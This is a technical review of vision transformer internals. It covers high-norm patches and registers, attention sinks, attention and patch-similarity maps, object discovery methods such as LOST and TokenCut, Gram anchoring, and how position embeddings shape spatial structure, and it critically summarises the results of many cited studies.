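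In the DINOv2 family, only the three largest models had high-norm patches. OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III also had them at Base size, while the original DINO did not. The reproducibility study *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* also found them in DeiT-III Small, so they don't begin at a fixed model size.

High-norm patches mostly occur where a patch looks very much like its four neighbours, such as in a plain background. To see what they contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens:

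| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The high-norm patches have lost much of their local information and gained information about the whole image. The gain is large on the Aircraft dataset and small on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse them to store global information. This barely harms classification, but the map of patch features is missing much of the local information at those positions.

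They trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, to provide storage that doesn't use up any patches. Registers take part in every layer and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared from the output of all three types of model they tested. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, although they used four in most experiments.

Registers reliably remove the spots, but they don't always produce better patch features. With registers, DINOv2's segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 46.6 to 47.9 and its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%, while DeiT-III and OpenCLIP hardly changed on either. The largest effect was on LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch features. Its success rate on VOC 2007 rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 features and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III features, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with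 OpenCLIP features. When Marouani and colleagues trained their own DINOv2 models, four registers made no difference on ADE20K (45.7 without, 45.6 with) and reduced the depth error on only one of three benchmarks.

### Moving the high norms without retraining

Retraining a large model to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to avoid this by looking for the components that create high-norm patches. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the norms jumped after the MLP of layer 6 (counting from zero), and fewer than ten of that layer's neurons had consistently high activations on the affected patches. The researchers call these register neurons. Each one was active on all the high-norm patches in an image and almost nowhere else.

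They then took the highest activation of each register neuron, copied it to a token of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen token, and so did the attention of the class token. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, even with activations as high as those of the register neurons. The method also worked when the chosen token was an extra one that started as all zeros and represented no part of the image.

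This "test-time register" worked nearly as well as trained registers. In DINOv2 ViT-L, it raised LOST's success rate on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same. The extra token also took on global information, since a probe correctly classified 84.5% of ImageNet pictures from it, the same as from a high-norm patch, compared with 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the picture.

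When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%, so the network depends on having a high-norm token somewhere. When they moved the high norms onto patches that contained misleading text, the text fooled CLIP in 7.5% of cases instead of 50.5%, which is about as effective as painting over the text. The rest of the network therefore loses the content of a patch that takes on a high norm, and that content doesn't reappear elsewhere.

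Registers and high-norm patches may still hold different information. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of token in DINOv2. A vision-language model described the register features mostly as objects and other high-level concepts, and the high-norm features mostly as texture and background. Removing the five most active register features lowered the cosine similarity between the original and altered final representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for the five most active high-norm features.

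These figures don't support much of a conclusion. Removing the five least active register features did almost the same damage, 47.05%, so the effect can't depend on what the features mean. The procedure also replaces each token with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. For the autoencoders trained only on special tokens, the reconstruction's cosine similarity to the original was about 0.63, and that error alone could do a lot of damage.

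These results also come from layer 8 of DINOv2 Small, a size at which Darcet and colleagues saw no high-norm patches. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, which can be done in any model. Their most useful result may be that replacing one of the four registers with its average had almost no effect, but replacing a second one abruptly reduced the similarity by about half.

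### How an attention sink forms

High-norm patches usually draw a lot of attention, which makes them attention sinks. Sinks are useful partly because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the picture is relevant to that head. If most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector has little effect, the head barely disturbs the other tokens.

The most detailed account of how sinks arise in vision transformers is *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, a post on a researcher's blog. It measures the attention that token $j$ receives as $c_j = \sum_i A_{ij}$, the sum of one column of the attention table. If attention were uniform, every token would score 1. The strongest sink in a 12-layer DINOv2 drew 292 times as much attention as the median token, and the sinks were the same four patches in every picture, a two-by-two block in the top left corner.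 According to the post, they form in these steps (counting layers from zero):

1. The position embeddings of the four patches point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to each other, compared with 0.68 among the rest. They are also 1.42 times as long.
2. During the first eight layers, attention keeps returning to these patches. Image content at first blurs their common direction (their similarity to each other falls to 0.45 in layer 2), but the attention layers restore it to 0.93.
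3. The MLP of layer 8 responds to this direction and lengthens the four vectors from 7.78 to 407 in a single step.
4. From then on, the four vectors are practically parallel, and other tokens attend to them heavily until the end.

The post gives good experimental evidence for the first step. Swapping the position embeddings of corner and centre patches reduced attention to the corner from 80.3 to 1.7 and raised attention to the centre from 1.0 to 79.8. The high norms moved too. Blocking attention to the four patches in layers 0 to 3 removed 98% of the later jump in norm, so the second step seems necessary for the third.

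These tokens almost certainly attract attention because of their direction rather than their length. Multiplying a token by 50 also multiplies its mean and standard deviation by 50, so after LayerNorm the attention layer receives the same vector as before. The interventions in the blog post confirm this. Swapping the directions of the keys between sinks and other tokens transferred 99% of the attention, swapping the keys' lengths changed less than 2%, and making ordinary tokens 50 times as long had no effect.

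*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) makes the same argument about normalization in language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) separated extreme activations from attention sinks in these models by moving the normalization layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes how extreme activations in language models also appear within a single layer.

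Jiang and colleagues found the opposite order, with high norms first and attention sinks right after. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they tracked the class token's attention to the patch it attends to most, while the blog post adds up attention from all tokens, which can build up earlier. Their intervention also doesn't show whether a patch's direction or its norm attracts attention, because when a register neuron adds a huge vector to a patch, it changes both, leaving the patch pointing in that vector's direction.

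In CLIP, the blog post instead traces the main sink to the class token's learned starting vector (the class embedding). The class token draws the most attention in the early and last layers, up to 110 times the median. Setting the class embedding to zero removed 99% of that attention, while setting the token's position embedding to zero changed it by only 0.5%. In the middle layers, a few patches that vary from picture to picture overtake the class token. Lu and colleagues observed how such patches, usually only two or three per picture, develop in CLIP ViT-L/14. In layers 9 and 10, these patches attend strongly to the class token and to themselves, and from layer 11 on, all other tokens attend to them.

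In the blog post's test, zeroing as many as eight of these patches barely changed CLIP's accuracy (54.19% before, 54.00% to 54.69% after), and the post concludes that they have no function. But when Lu and colleagues masked a sink in CLIP, another patch took over its role, and masking that one led to the next, in a roughly fixed order. Zeroing a few sinks may therefore only shift their role to other patches, which undermines the post's conclusion. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons, they prevented any patch from taking over, and their model lost accuracy.

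It is less clear how far to trust the blog's account of DINOv2. No peer-reviewed study seems to have confirmed the role of the corner embeddings. The four fixed corner patches also don't match the high-norm patches of Darcet and colleagues. Those patches depend on the picture and did not appear in DINOv2 at Base size, which the post seems to use. Some of the post's figures are also inconsistent. For example, it gives the norm of the sinks as 48 times that of other tokens in one place and 407 times in another, but its own table lists 407 as the norm itself.

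The blog post also reports four fixed sink patches in SigLIP, a relative of CLIP without a class token, and says position embeddings cause them too. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) provides independent support. While debugging a household robot's cameras, a robotics team found that a few of SigLIP's position embeddings had extreme norms, in one case 313 against an average of 22, and that those patches drew attention whatever the camera showed. The team added registers, initialized them from the position embeddings with the most extreme norms, and replaced those embeddings with an average. The blog post suggests that SigLIP needs patches as sinks because it has no class token to serve as one. That explanation fits SigLIP and CLIP, but DINOv2 has a class token and still uses patches as sinks.

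### Are high norms only a symptom?

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that the high norms are a late by-product of a more basic tendency, which they call lazy aggregation. In their view, networks trained on whole-image labels store global information in background patches because these patches are plentiful and attention easily carries information to them from the object.

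Their measure is the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token at the output. In pictures with one marked object, they checked how often the most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box:

| Model | High-norm patches | Most similar patch inside the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised ResNet (convolutional) | no | 68.4% |
| Supervised ViT | yes | 42.7% |
| Supervised ViT with registers | no | 41.5% |
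| DINO ViT | no | 45.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | yes | 39.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT with registers | no | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high norms but did not bring the most similar patch back to the object. DINO had the same problem even though it never had high norms. The score was also low from the start of training, whereas high-norm patches in DINOv2 appear only later. These results strongly suggest that high norms do not cause the mismatch.

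Shi and colleagues tested how the mismatch affects classification by covering the patches of the input picture most similar to the class token. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half of the picture covered, and for ViT-B/16 it rose by 1.2%. When they covered 70% of the picture starting from the *least* similar patches, accuracy fell by up to 60%.

So the network takes its evidence from the object, and the background tokens resemble the class token because they have picked up information from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues call the background patches shortcuts, a term that describes where the network keeps its summary. It doesn't mean that the model recognizes objects by their background. Their finding also fits the inverted patch maps of Schaffer and colleagues.

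The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small, the share of hits inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%. Larger patches, which leave fewer pure background tokens, had a similar effect and reduced accuracy by a similar amount. These less accurate classifiers may also differ in other ways. *Beyond Classification* (2026) offers a mathematical argument that training favours background patches as storage, but it concerns a single layer of simplified attention and assumes that the background hardly varies between pictures.

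Their remedy is more convincing. For each dimension, they compute the summary as the average over the patches whose values change least when the vector is smoothed, instead of letting the network form it freely. These patches lie mostly on the object. The share of hits rose from 42.7% to 55.1% for the supervised model and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO, and the high norms disappeared. With CLIP ViT-B/16, segmentation of the VOC pictures from text labels improved from 49.0 to 75.0 mIoU. Registers, by comparison, give the stored information a better place but don't stop the network from collecting it early.

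### What last-layer attention maps leave out

Researchers often explain a classification by overlaying the class token's last-layer attention on the image. This assumes that the class token's final vector is roughly an average of the patches, weighted by that attention. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption and test it in the four sizes of DINOv2.

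In a model with registers, the output of the last attention layer for the class token has two parts (leaving aside the class token's attention to itself):

$$o_{cls} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j.$$

The attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. In the Small and Base models, the class token attended mostly to patches, while in the Large and giant models it attended more to registers. In the giant model, the balance varied a great deal between pictures, and for some the class token gave almost no attention to the patches.

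A token can receive high attention without having much influence on the output, so Lappe and Giese also computed the output with only the patches or only the registers. They compared each version with the full output using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two sets of vectors match in which pictures they place near each other. In the Small and Base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the giant model, they reproduced it poorly, and the registers alone came closer. A classifier trained on the full output also did badly in the two larger models when it received only the patch part. For one picture with a clean and plausible attention map, the patch part, which is all the map describes, was practically unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092.

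This would be harmless if the registers held the same content for every picture, but the classification results suggest that they don't. The register with the largest norm in the giant model has an average similarity of 0.9989 between pictures, but this figure reflects very large values in a few dimensions, which LayerNorm shrinks before attention. The remaining dimensions can still differ between pictures.

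Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem, because the class token can serve as a register too. Its residual stream carries forward anything it collected earlier. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, this carried-over vector was much longer than the vector the patches added in the last layer, and the class token already resembled its final state one layer before that. In the three smaller models, the class token changed sharply in the last layer. So the late readout that other experiments found in small and medium-sized models may not occur in the largest ones.

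Lappe and Giese recommend building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers, so that the final vector has to come from the patches. But there are also arguments for registers. Lappe and Giese's own results for the widely used Base model show no such disconnect. Without registers, larger models would hold the global information in high-norm patches. A map that highlights an empty piece of background is no more faithful than one that omits the registers, although it is easier to recognize as wrong. The registers also got their content from the patches in earlier layers, so the final vector still depends on the patches, even though this dependence isn't visible in the last layer.

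Registers can also be useful in themselves. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model for image sequences in which each frame has its own registers. These registers exchange information between frames, and the researchers keep them for later tasks rather than discarding them.

Registers improve attention maps by some measures but not others. Jiang and colleagues turned the last-layer maps of DINOv2 ViT-L into outlines of the main object and compared them with hand-drawn ones. Trained registers raised the share of correct pixels from 87.6% to 91.4% but lowered the overlap score from 38.3 to 33.9. A good score would show that the map finds the object, but not that the class token got its information from the patches the map highlights.

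Lappe and Giese recommend a design close to CaiT, which was somewhat less accurate at classification than the standard design in Marouani and colleagues' comparison. The attention bias that narrowed this gap might bring back part of the problem, because it also adds a vector that does not come from any patch in the last layer. Neither group tested whether CaiT's attention maps describe its output any better.

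## What similarity maps between patches measure

A patch similarity map is another common way to picture what a vision transformer has computed. To draw one, a researcher chooses a reference patch, takes its vector $x_i$ at some layer, and computes its cosine similarity to the vector of every other patch:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}.$$

Comparing the vector of one reference patch with those of all patches in a ViT-B/16 gives 196 similarity values, which the researcher draws as colours on the 14-by-14 grid. If the reference patch lies on a dog, a good map highlights the rest of the dog and leaves the lawn dark. Two patches can have similar vectors because they show the same thing, because they lie close together, or because all tokens in the picture have something in common, so such a map alone does not show that the network understands the layout of the scene.

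### Similarity and attention

A similarity map looks much like an attention map, but it shows the cosine similarity between patch vectors. Cosine similarity compares the same kind of vector from each patch, so it is symmetric, and all patches can score highly at once. Attention compares one patch's query with another's key, and its weights add up to a fixed total, so a higher weight for one patch leaves less for the others. The network uses attention weights to move information between patches, but it never computes the cosine similarities.

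Cosine similarity and attention scores can rank patches in opposite orders. Suppose two patches have the same vector, $(1, 0)$, and a third has $(0, -1)$. Suppose also that a head's query matrix leaves vectors unchanged, while its key matrix turns them by 90 degrees, so the keys are $(0, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. For the first patch's query, the identical patch scores 0 and the third patch scores 1. The head therefore attends more to the third patch, even though its cosine similarity to the first is 0 and the identical patch's is 1.

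Cosine similarity also depends on any component that all tokens share. The vectors $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ have a similarity of 0. If every token also has a 5 in the third place, the similarity rises to 25/26, or about 0.96, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. A map with high values everywhere may therefore still contain useful distinctions, and whether a reader can see them depends on the colour scale.

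### Finding objects without labels

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced LOST, the object-finding method that benefited from registers in DINOv2. It compares the patches' keys from the last attention layer of DINO, joined across all heads, and works in four steps:

1. Connect two patches if the dot product of their keys is zero or more.
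2. Choose the patch with the fewest connections as a seed. This assumes that the object covers less of the picture than the background, and that its patches resemble each other but not the background.
3. From the 100 patches with the fewest connections, add those connected to the seed.
4. Mark every patch whose dot products with this group add up to zero or more, keep the connected region that contains the seed, and draw a box around it.

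On the VOC 2007 pictures, the box was correct 61.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a box drawn from DINO's class-token attention.

TokenCut, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, proposed about five months later, uses the whole table of similarities instead of growing a region from one seed. It links two patches with a weight of 1 if their similarity is at least 0.2, and with a tiny weight otherwise. Then it looks for the split into two groups, $A$ and $B$, that minimizes

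$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)},$$

where $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between the groups and $C(A,V)$ the total weight of all links from $A$ to the whole picture. The denominators matter because cutting off a single patch would otherwise often be the cheapest solution. Trying every split would take far too long, so TokenCut computes an approximate answer from an eigenvector of the link table. With the same DINO model it reached 68.8% on VOC 2007.

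Both methods depend on the features of one model family. *DINOv3* (2025) reran TokenCut on newer models, using output tokens instead of keys and tuning the similarity threshold for each model. The small DINO model now scored 61.1%, the giant DINOv2 55.6% and the largest DINOv3 66.1%. SigLIP 2 scored only 20.5% and Web-DINO, a larger relative of DINO, 26.1%.

Yet SigLIP 2 and Web-DINO did much better when the researchers trained a linear layer to label each patch. Both scored 42.7 mIoU on ADE20K, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2. A linear layer can pick out the directions that separate one category from another, while cosine similarity compares whole vectors, including whatever is irrelevant to the task. So a poor similarity map doesn't mean that the tokens lack information about objects.

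A good map may also partly reflect the patches' positions. Wang and colleagues note that TokenCut's features already include position through the position embeddings. Patches of one object usually lie next to each other, so position may help TokenCut group them, but its success rate doesn't show how much.

### Gram anchoring

The DINOv3 paper used similarity maps to diagnose a training problem and then to repair it. During training of the model, which has nearly 7 billion parameters, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation accuracy began to fall after about 200,000 iterations. The similarity maps at that point were smooth and well localized. By 600,000 iterations, many unrelated patches had become similar to the reference patch. The similarity between the class token and the patches also rose, which suggests that global information was spreading into the patch tokens. High-norm patches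 were not the cause, since the model had registers and the norms stayed stable.

Their remedy, Gram anchoring, trains the model to keep the similarities it had earlier. Let $X_S$ be the matrix of the current model's patch vectors for one picture, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix for an earlier copy of the model, called the Gram teacher. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{Gram} = \left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2.$$

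Each entry of $X_S X_S^\top$ is the cosine similarity of two patches, so this Gram matrix contains all the picture's similarity maps, one per row. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of maps. The vectors themselves can change without affecting the loss if an orthogonal matrix $Q$ rotates all of them together, because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$.

The team added this loss after a million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. It worked better still when the teacher processed the pictures at twice the resolution and its feature maps were then reduced to the normal size:

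| Gram teacher | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, ADE20K (higher is better) | Depth error, NYU (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| From iteration 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| From iteration 200,000, double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| From iteration 100,000, double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

A teacher from iteration 1,000,000 gave worse results, as would be expected if its own maps had already deteriorated. Other fields have since adopted the method. For example, *HERO*, a 2026 encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses it in a second stage of training. This *HERO* is unrelated to the one that compared CLIP's attention maps.

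This repair hardly affects classification, changing ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.3 points. It is less clear what the repair preserves in the patch tokens. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated two things that a sharp map might indicate. One is that a linear regression can recover a patch's colours, edges and texture from its token, and the other is that patches can be matched between two views. To test matching, they cut out a tenth of a picture, enlarged it to full size, and checked how often the original patch most similar to a patch in the enlarged crop lay inside the cropped region.

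They trained models of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without iBOT. This loss, also used in DINOv2 and DINOv3, makes the model predict the features of hidden patches. In the Base model, iBOT lowered the share of correct matches in the last layer by 16.9 points but left colour and texture about as easy to recover. In the Large model, it raised matching by 3.3 points and made all the measured appearance features harder to recover from the last layer. The Large model's maps followed fine structures such as windows, so a viewer would probably have guessed that it kept more visual detail.

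Gram anchoring also had mixed effects. In the Base model with iBOT, it raised correct matches from 24.8% to 30.1%, and to 40.8% when the first Gram teacher was a model trained without iBOT. In the Large model, the teacher trained without iBOT made colour and texture easier to recover but made matching worse.

Weng and colleagues suggest that this happens because a Gram matrix only relates patches within one view. That might matter because, by the algebra above, rotating the features of one view by $Q_1$ and those of the other by $Q_2$ would leave both Gram matrices unchanged, but the features of matching patches could then point in different directions. These models were much smaller than the original DINOv3 and trained on far less data, so the numbers may not carry over. The results still show that a model can keep its similarity maps while losing some kinds of local information.

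### How closely similarity follows distance

Looking at a few maps is a poor way to compare networks. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, therefore summarizes all of them in one number, the spatial similarity-distance correlation (SSDC):

$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right).$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Spearman's correlation replaces both lists of values with their ranks and then correlates the ranks. A positive SSDC means that closer patches tend to be more alike.

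Take three patches in a row, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.9 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. The similarities have ranks 3, 2 and 1. The distances are 1, 1 and 2, so the first two pairs tie as the closest and get rank 2.5 each, while the third gets rank 1. Both lists have a mean of 2, so the deviations from the mean are $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, -1)$, and

$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \frac{0.5 + 0 + 1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1.5}} = 0.87.$$

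This is the highest possible value here, because the two nearby pairs have equal distances but unequal similarities.

SSDC depends only on the ranks of the similarities. Values of 0.9003, 0.9002 and 0.9001 would also give 0.87, so a high SSDC can come from differences too small to see on a map. Mannes also averages the similarities over a batch of pictures before ranking them, so the score describes the batch average, and single pictures may look quite different.

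### The permutation test

A high SSDC could come from the position signals or simply from the photographs, where neighbouring patches often show the same sky or the same wall. To separate the two, Mannes shuffles the contents of the patches while the position signals stay in place. If similarity depends on content alone, each similarity moves with its pair of patches. In the example, there are three possible arrangements, not counting mirror images:

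| Order in the row | Similarity of the two outer patches | SSDC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.9 | −0.87 |

The average over all shufflings is 0 for any number of patches, because each pair of grid positions gets the same average rank. If similarity depended on position alone, every shuffling would still give 0.87.

Mannes applied the test to 12-layer networks with about 22 million parameters, trained on 100 ImageNet classes with four random seeds per variant. Untrained networks without any position signal had an SSDC of 0.57 to 0.64 on ordinary pictures. Mannes attributes this to the architecture and to the statistics of natural images. But a network without position signals treats its patches as an unordered set, so the architecture can't supply the layout. The spatial pattern must come from the pictures, and the random layers evidently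 preserve much of it.

After training, the networks without position signals started from a lower SSDC, which rose sharply in the early layers and kept growing. When Mannes shuffled the patches, SSDC fell to almost zero in every layer. This drop was inevitable because the tokens in such a network move with their contents, so it confirms that the test works but is not a discovery about these networks.

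In the networks with position signals, whether learned vectors, fixed sinusoidal vectors or rotary encoding, a substantial part of the SSDC survived the shuffling. This part peaked within the first few layers with learned and sinusoidal vectors, but grew gradually with depth with rotary encoding. The added position vectors could account for part of the early peak if neighbouring positions have similar vectors. But in the networks with learned vectors, the first block alone raised the SSDC by 0.47, so that block must strengthen the pattern. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the tokens, so the attention layers must have created the pattern in the networks that use it.

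In another variant, Mannes reshuffled the patches at every training step while the position vectors stayed in place. No SSDC survived the test in these networks, just as in the networks with no position signal. This is probably because training doesn't make the vectors of neighbouring positions similar when position carries no information about which patches are adjacent in the image. So the surviving structure requires a stable link between position vectors and places in the image during training.

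Mannes also weakened the learned position vectors in trained networks. The rise in SSDC over the first block fell from 0.47 to 0.31 when the vectors were at 80% of their normal size, to 0.05 at half size, and to exactly zero at 40%. Rounding or a cut-off probably produced the zero, because a difference between two measured correlations is unlikely to be exactly zero in all four networks. The networks also performed worse on heavily compressed pictures as the vectors shrank. As Mannes points out, this doesn't prove that the spatial pattern makes a network robust, because shrinking the vectors also weakens everything else that depends on position.

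All of these networks were small, and Mannes tested no large pre-trained models. Another experiment fills part of that gap.

### The same pixels on a shifted grid

In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026; not the group that proposed lazy aggregation) studied 14 pre-trained models. They cut two overlapping crops from the same picture, one shifted sideways from the other by one, two or three patches. The patches in the overlap contain the same pixels but lie in different columns of the two grids. If tokens described only the content of their patches, matching tokens would have a similarity of 1.

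In DINOv2, the similarity was 0.68 after a shift of one patch and 0.53 after a shift of three. In DINOv3, it fell from 0.93 to 0.66 between the same two shifts. In some other models, nearly all of the drop in similarity came with the first patch of shift. For example, CLIP had a similarity of 0.68 after one patch and 0.67 after three, and SigLIP 2 rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

The researchers then gave matching patches the same position signal in both crops. The table shows the result for a shift of three patches. For comparison, the last column gives the similarity of *different* patches in the same picture, three rows and three columns apart, which they measured in a separate experiment:

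| Model | Same pixels, shifted grid | Same pixels, position signals aligned | Different patches in one picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.917 |
| DINOv2 | 0.527 | 0.578 | 0.472 |
| DINOv3 | 0.656 | 0.962 | 0.468 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.742 | 0.934 | 0.624 |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.865 | 0.646 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.687 | 0.620 | 0.463 |
| BEiT | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that mismatched position signals must cause the loss of similarity, because the overlapping pixels are the same. Their results support this only for some models. Aligning the signals closed about 89% of the gap to perfect similarity in DINOv3 but only about 11% in DINOv2, and it lowered the similarity in SigLIP 2. Tokens for the same pixels can differ even when their position signals match, because each crop contains a strip of the picture that the other lacks, and attention carries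 information from that strip into the overlap.

The last column is needed to interpret any of these similarities. BEiT scores 0.9997 for matching patches across crops, but unrelated patches in the same picture score 0.999, so the value mainly reflects that BEiT's tokens are all alike. The original DINO has the same problem to a lesser degree. DINOv3 separates matching patches from different ones better than DINO does, even though its matching patches score 0.66 and DINO's score 0.96. In CLIP, patches with the same pixels on a shifted grid are hardly more alike than patches that show different parts of the scene.

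### Matching two camera views

A stereo experiment tests the same dependence with real differences in viewpoint. Shi and colleagues used 370 pairs of frames, each pair taken by two cameras side by side. A point in the left picture appears in the same row of the right picture, shifted sideways by a distance called the disparity. For each location in the left picture, they computed its similarity to every location in that row and turned the similarities into weights with a softmax. They took the weighted average position as the match. The error is the difference between the estimated and true disparity, measured in pixels on pictures 448 pixels wide.

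They repeated this after removing the position signals, after shuffling them in the same way for both pictures, and after shuffling them independently:

| Model | Position signal | Intact | Removed | Shuffled alike | Shuffled independently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | absolute | 11.4 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 63.9 |
| DINOv2 | absolute | 12.6 | 38.1 | 9.9 | 65.3 |
| CLIP | absolute | 21.4 | 53.8 | 19.2 | 66.8 |
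| DINOv3 | rotary | 11.7 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| BEiT | relative | 29.0 | 46.3 | 42.7 | 60.6 |

(A relative signal adds a learned number to each attention score, depending on the offset between the two patches.)

The models with absolute embeddings matched slightly better when their position vectors were wrong in the same way for both pictures. Shi and colleagues infer that correspondence depends more on consistent position signals than on correct ones. Shuffling the vectors independently for each picture harmed matching more than removing them, presumably because identical position vectors then pulled the estimate towards the wrong place.

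Position alone could explain the good results. The researchers chose pictures in which most disparities are smaller than a single patch, so the correct match is nearly always at or near the same grid position in the other picture. Tokens that stored only a unique tag for their position would therefore do well. Shuffling both pictures in the same way keeps these tags and may even make them more distinct, because neighbouring positions no longer have similar tags. The experiment is good evidence that position strongly influences similarity, but weak evidence that the models match patches by what the pictures show. Tests on pictures with larger disparities would distinguish matching by position from matching by content.

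When position signals were removed from the supervised ViT and CLIP, different patches had a similarity of 0.999, making them almost indistinguishable. But both models had been trained with these signals, and networks that Mannes trained without them developed spatial structure from content alone. The high similarity therefore shows how much a trained model relies on its position signals, not how much spatial structure content could provide.

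In stereo matching, BEiT's average error was more than twice DINO's, but the true disparity was among the five best matches for 53% of locations, compared with 56% for DINO. When all similarities are close to 1, as they are in BEiT, the softmax gives similar weight to the whole row, and the average moves away from the correct location even if that location scores highest. The small differences between BEiT's tokens therefore contain information about matching, although the near-1 scores themselves are not evidence of it.

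### Similarity and spatial reasoning

A network reasons about space only if it uses a relation between patches, such as "above" or "inside", to reach its answer. Similarity maps can show that tokens vary systematically across the grid, and the permutation test can show that position causes part of this variation, but neither shows that the network uses the variation. Mannes's untrained networks, which had learned nothing, still had an SSDC of around 0.6.

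The features a map compares also limit what it can explain. Many maps compare the patch tokens after the last block, which have no effect on the label in a model that classifies from the class token. LOST compares keys from the last attention layer, which the class token does use, but the layer compares those keys with the class token's query, not with each other.

Even in earlier layers, high similarity doesn't mean that two tokens contain the same spatial information. Shi and colleagues tracked matching patches from two shifted crops through VGGT, a model that reconstructs scenes from several pictures and builds on DINOv2. Over the 24 layers that combine the views, the similarity between matching patches fell to its lowest point around layers 6 to 10, then rose to nearly 1. Matching patches lay three columns apart in the two crops, and from layer 13 on, a small probe network could predict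 each patch's row and column from its token with almost 100% accuracy. The tokens still encoded their different positions, but the difference was too small to show in a similarity map.

Shi and colleagues suggest that VGGT computes a common coordinate system for the views. That would be a form of spatial reasoning, but neither the similarities nor the probe can show that VGGT does this. A direct test would change the tokens along the directions that encode position and measure whether the reconstructed scene changes accordingly.

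## Learned position embeddings and where they are stored

A model with absolute position embeddings gets all its information about where patches lie from one table of learned vectors. The table is easy to inspect, but the vectors are harder to follow through the network once the model adds them to the image content.

### The grid inside the table

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared the position vectors of a trained ViT-L/32 and found that nearby patches have similar vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. The position table only numbers the patches in reading order, so nothing in the design records that patch 15 of a 14-by-14 grid lies directly below patch 1. The pattern of similarities has to come from the training images, and it didn't form when Mannes reshuffled the patches at every training step.

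A simple model produces the same pattern. Suppose each position vector is the sum of a row vector and a column vector, $p_{r,c} = a_r + b_c$, where all $a_r$ and $b_c$ have length 1 and every row vector is orthogonal to every column vector. Then

$$\cos(p_{r,c},\, p_{r',c'}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_r \cdot a_{r'} + b_c \cdot b_{c'}\right).$$

Suppose the dot product of two row vectors, or of two column vectors, is 0.4 when they are two steps apart and 0 when they are four apart. A patch four columns away in the same row then has a similarity of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 to the reference patch. A patch two rows and two columns away is also four steps away, but its similarity is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. On a similarity map, the higher similarity along the same row and column appears as a cross through the reference patch.

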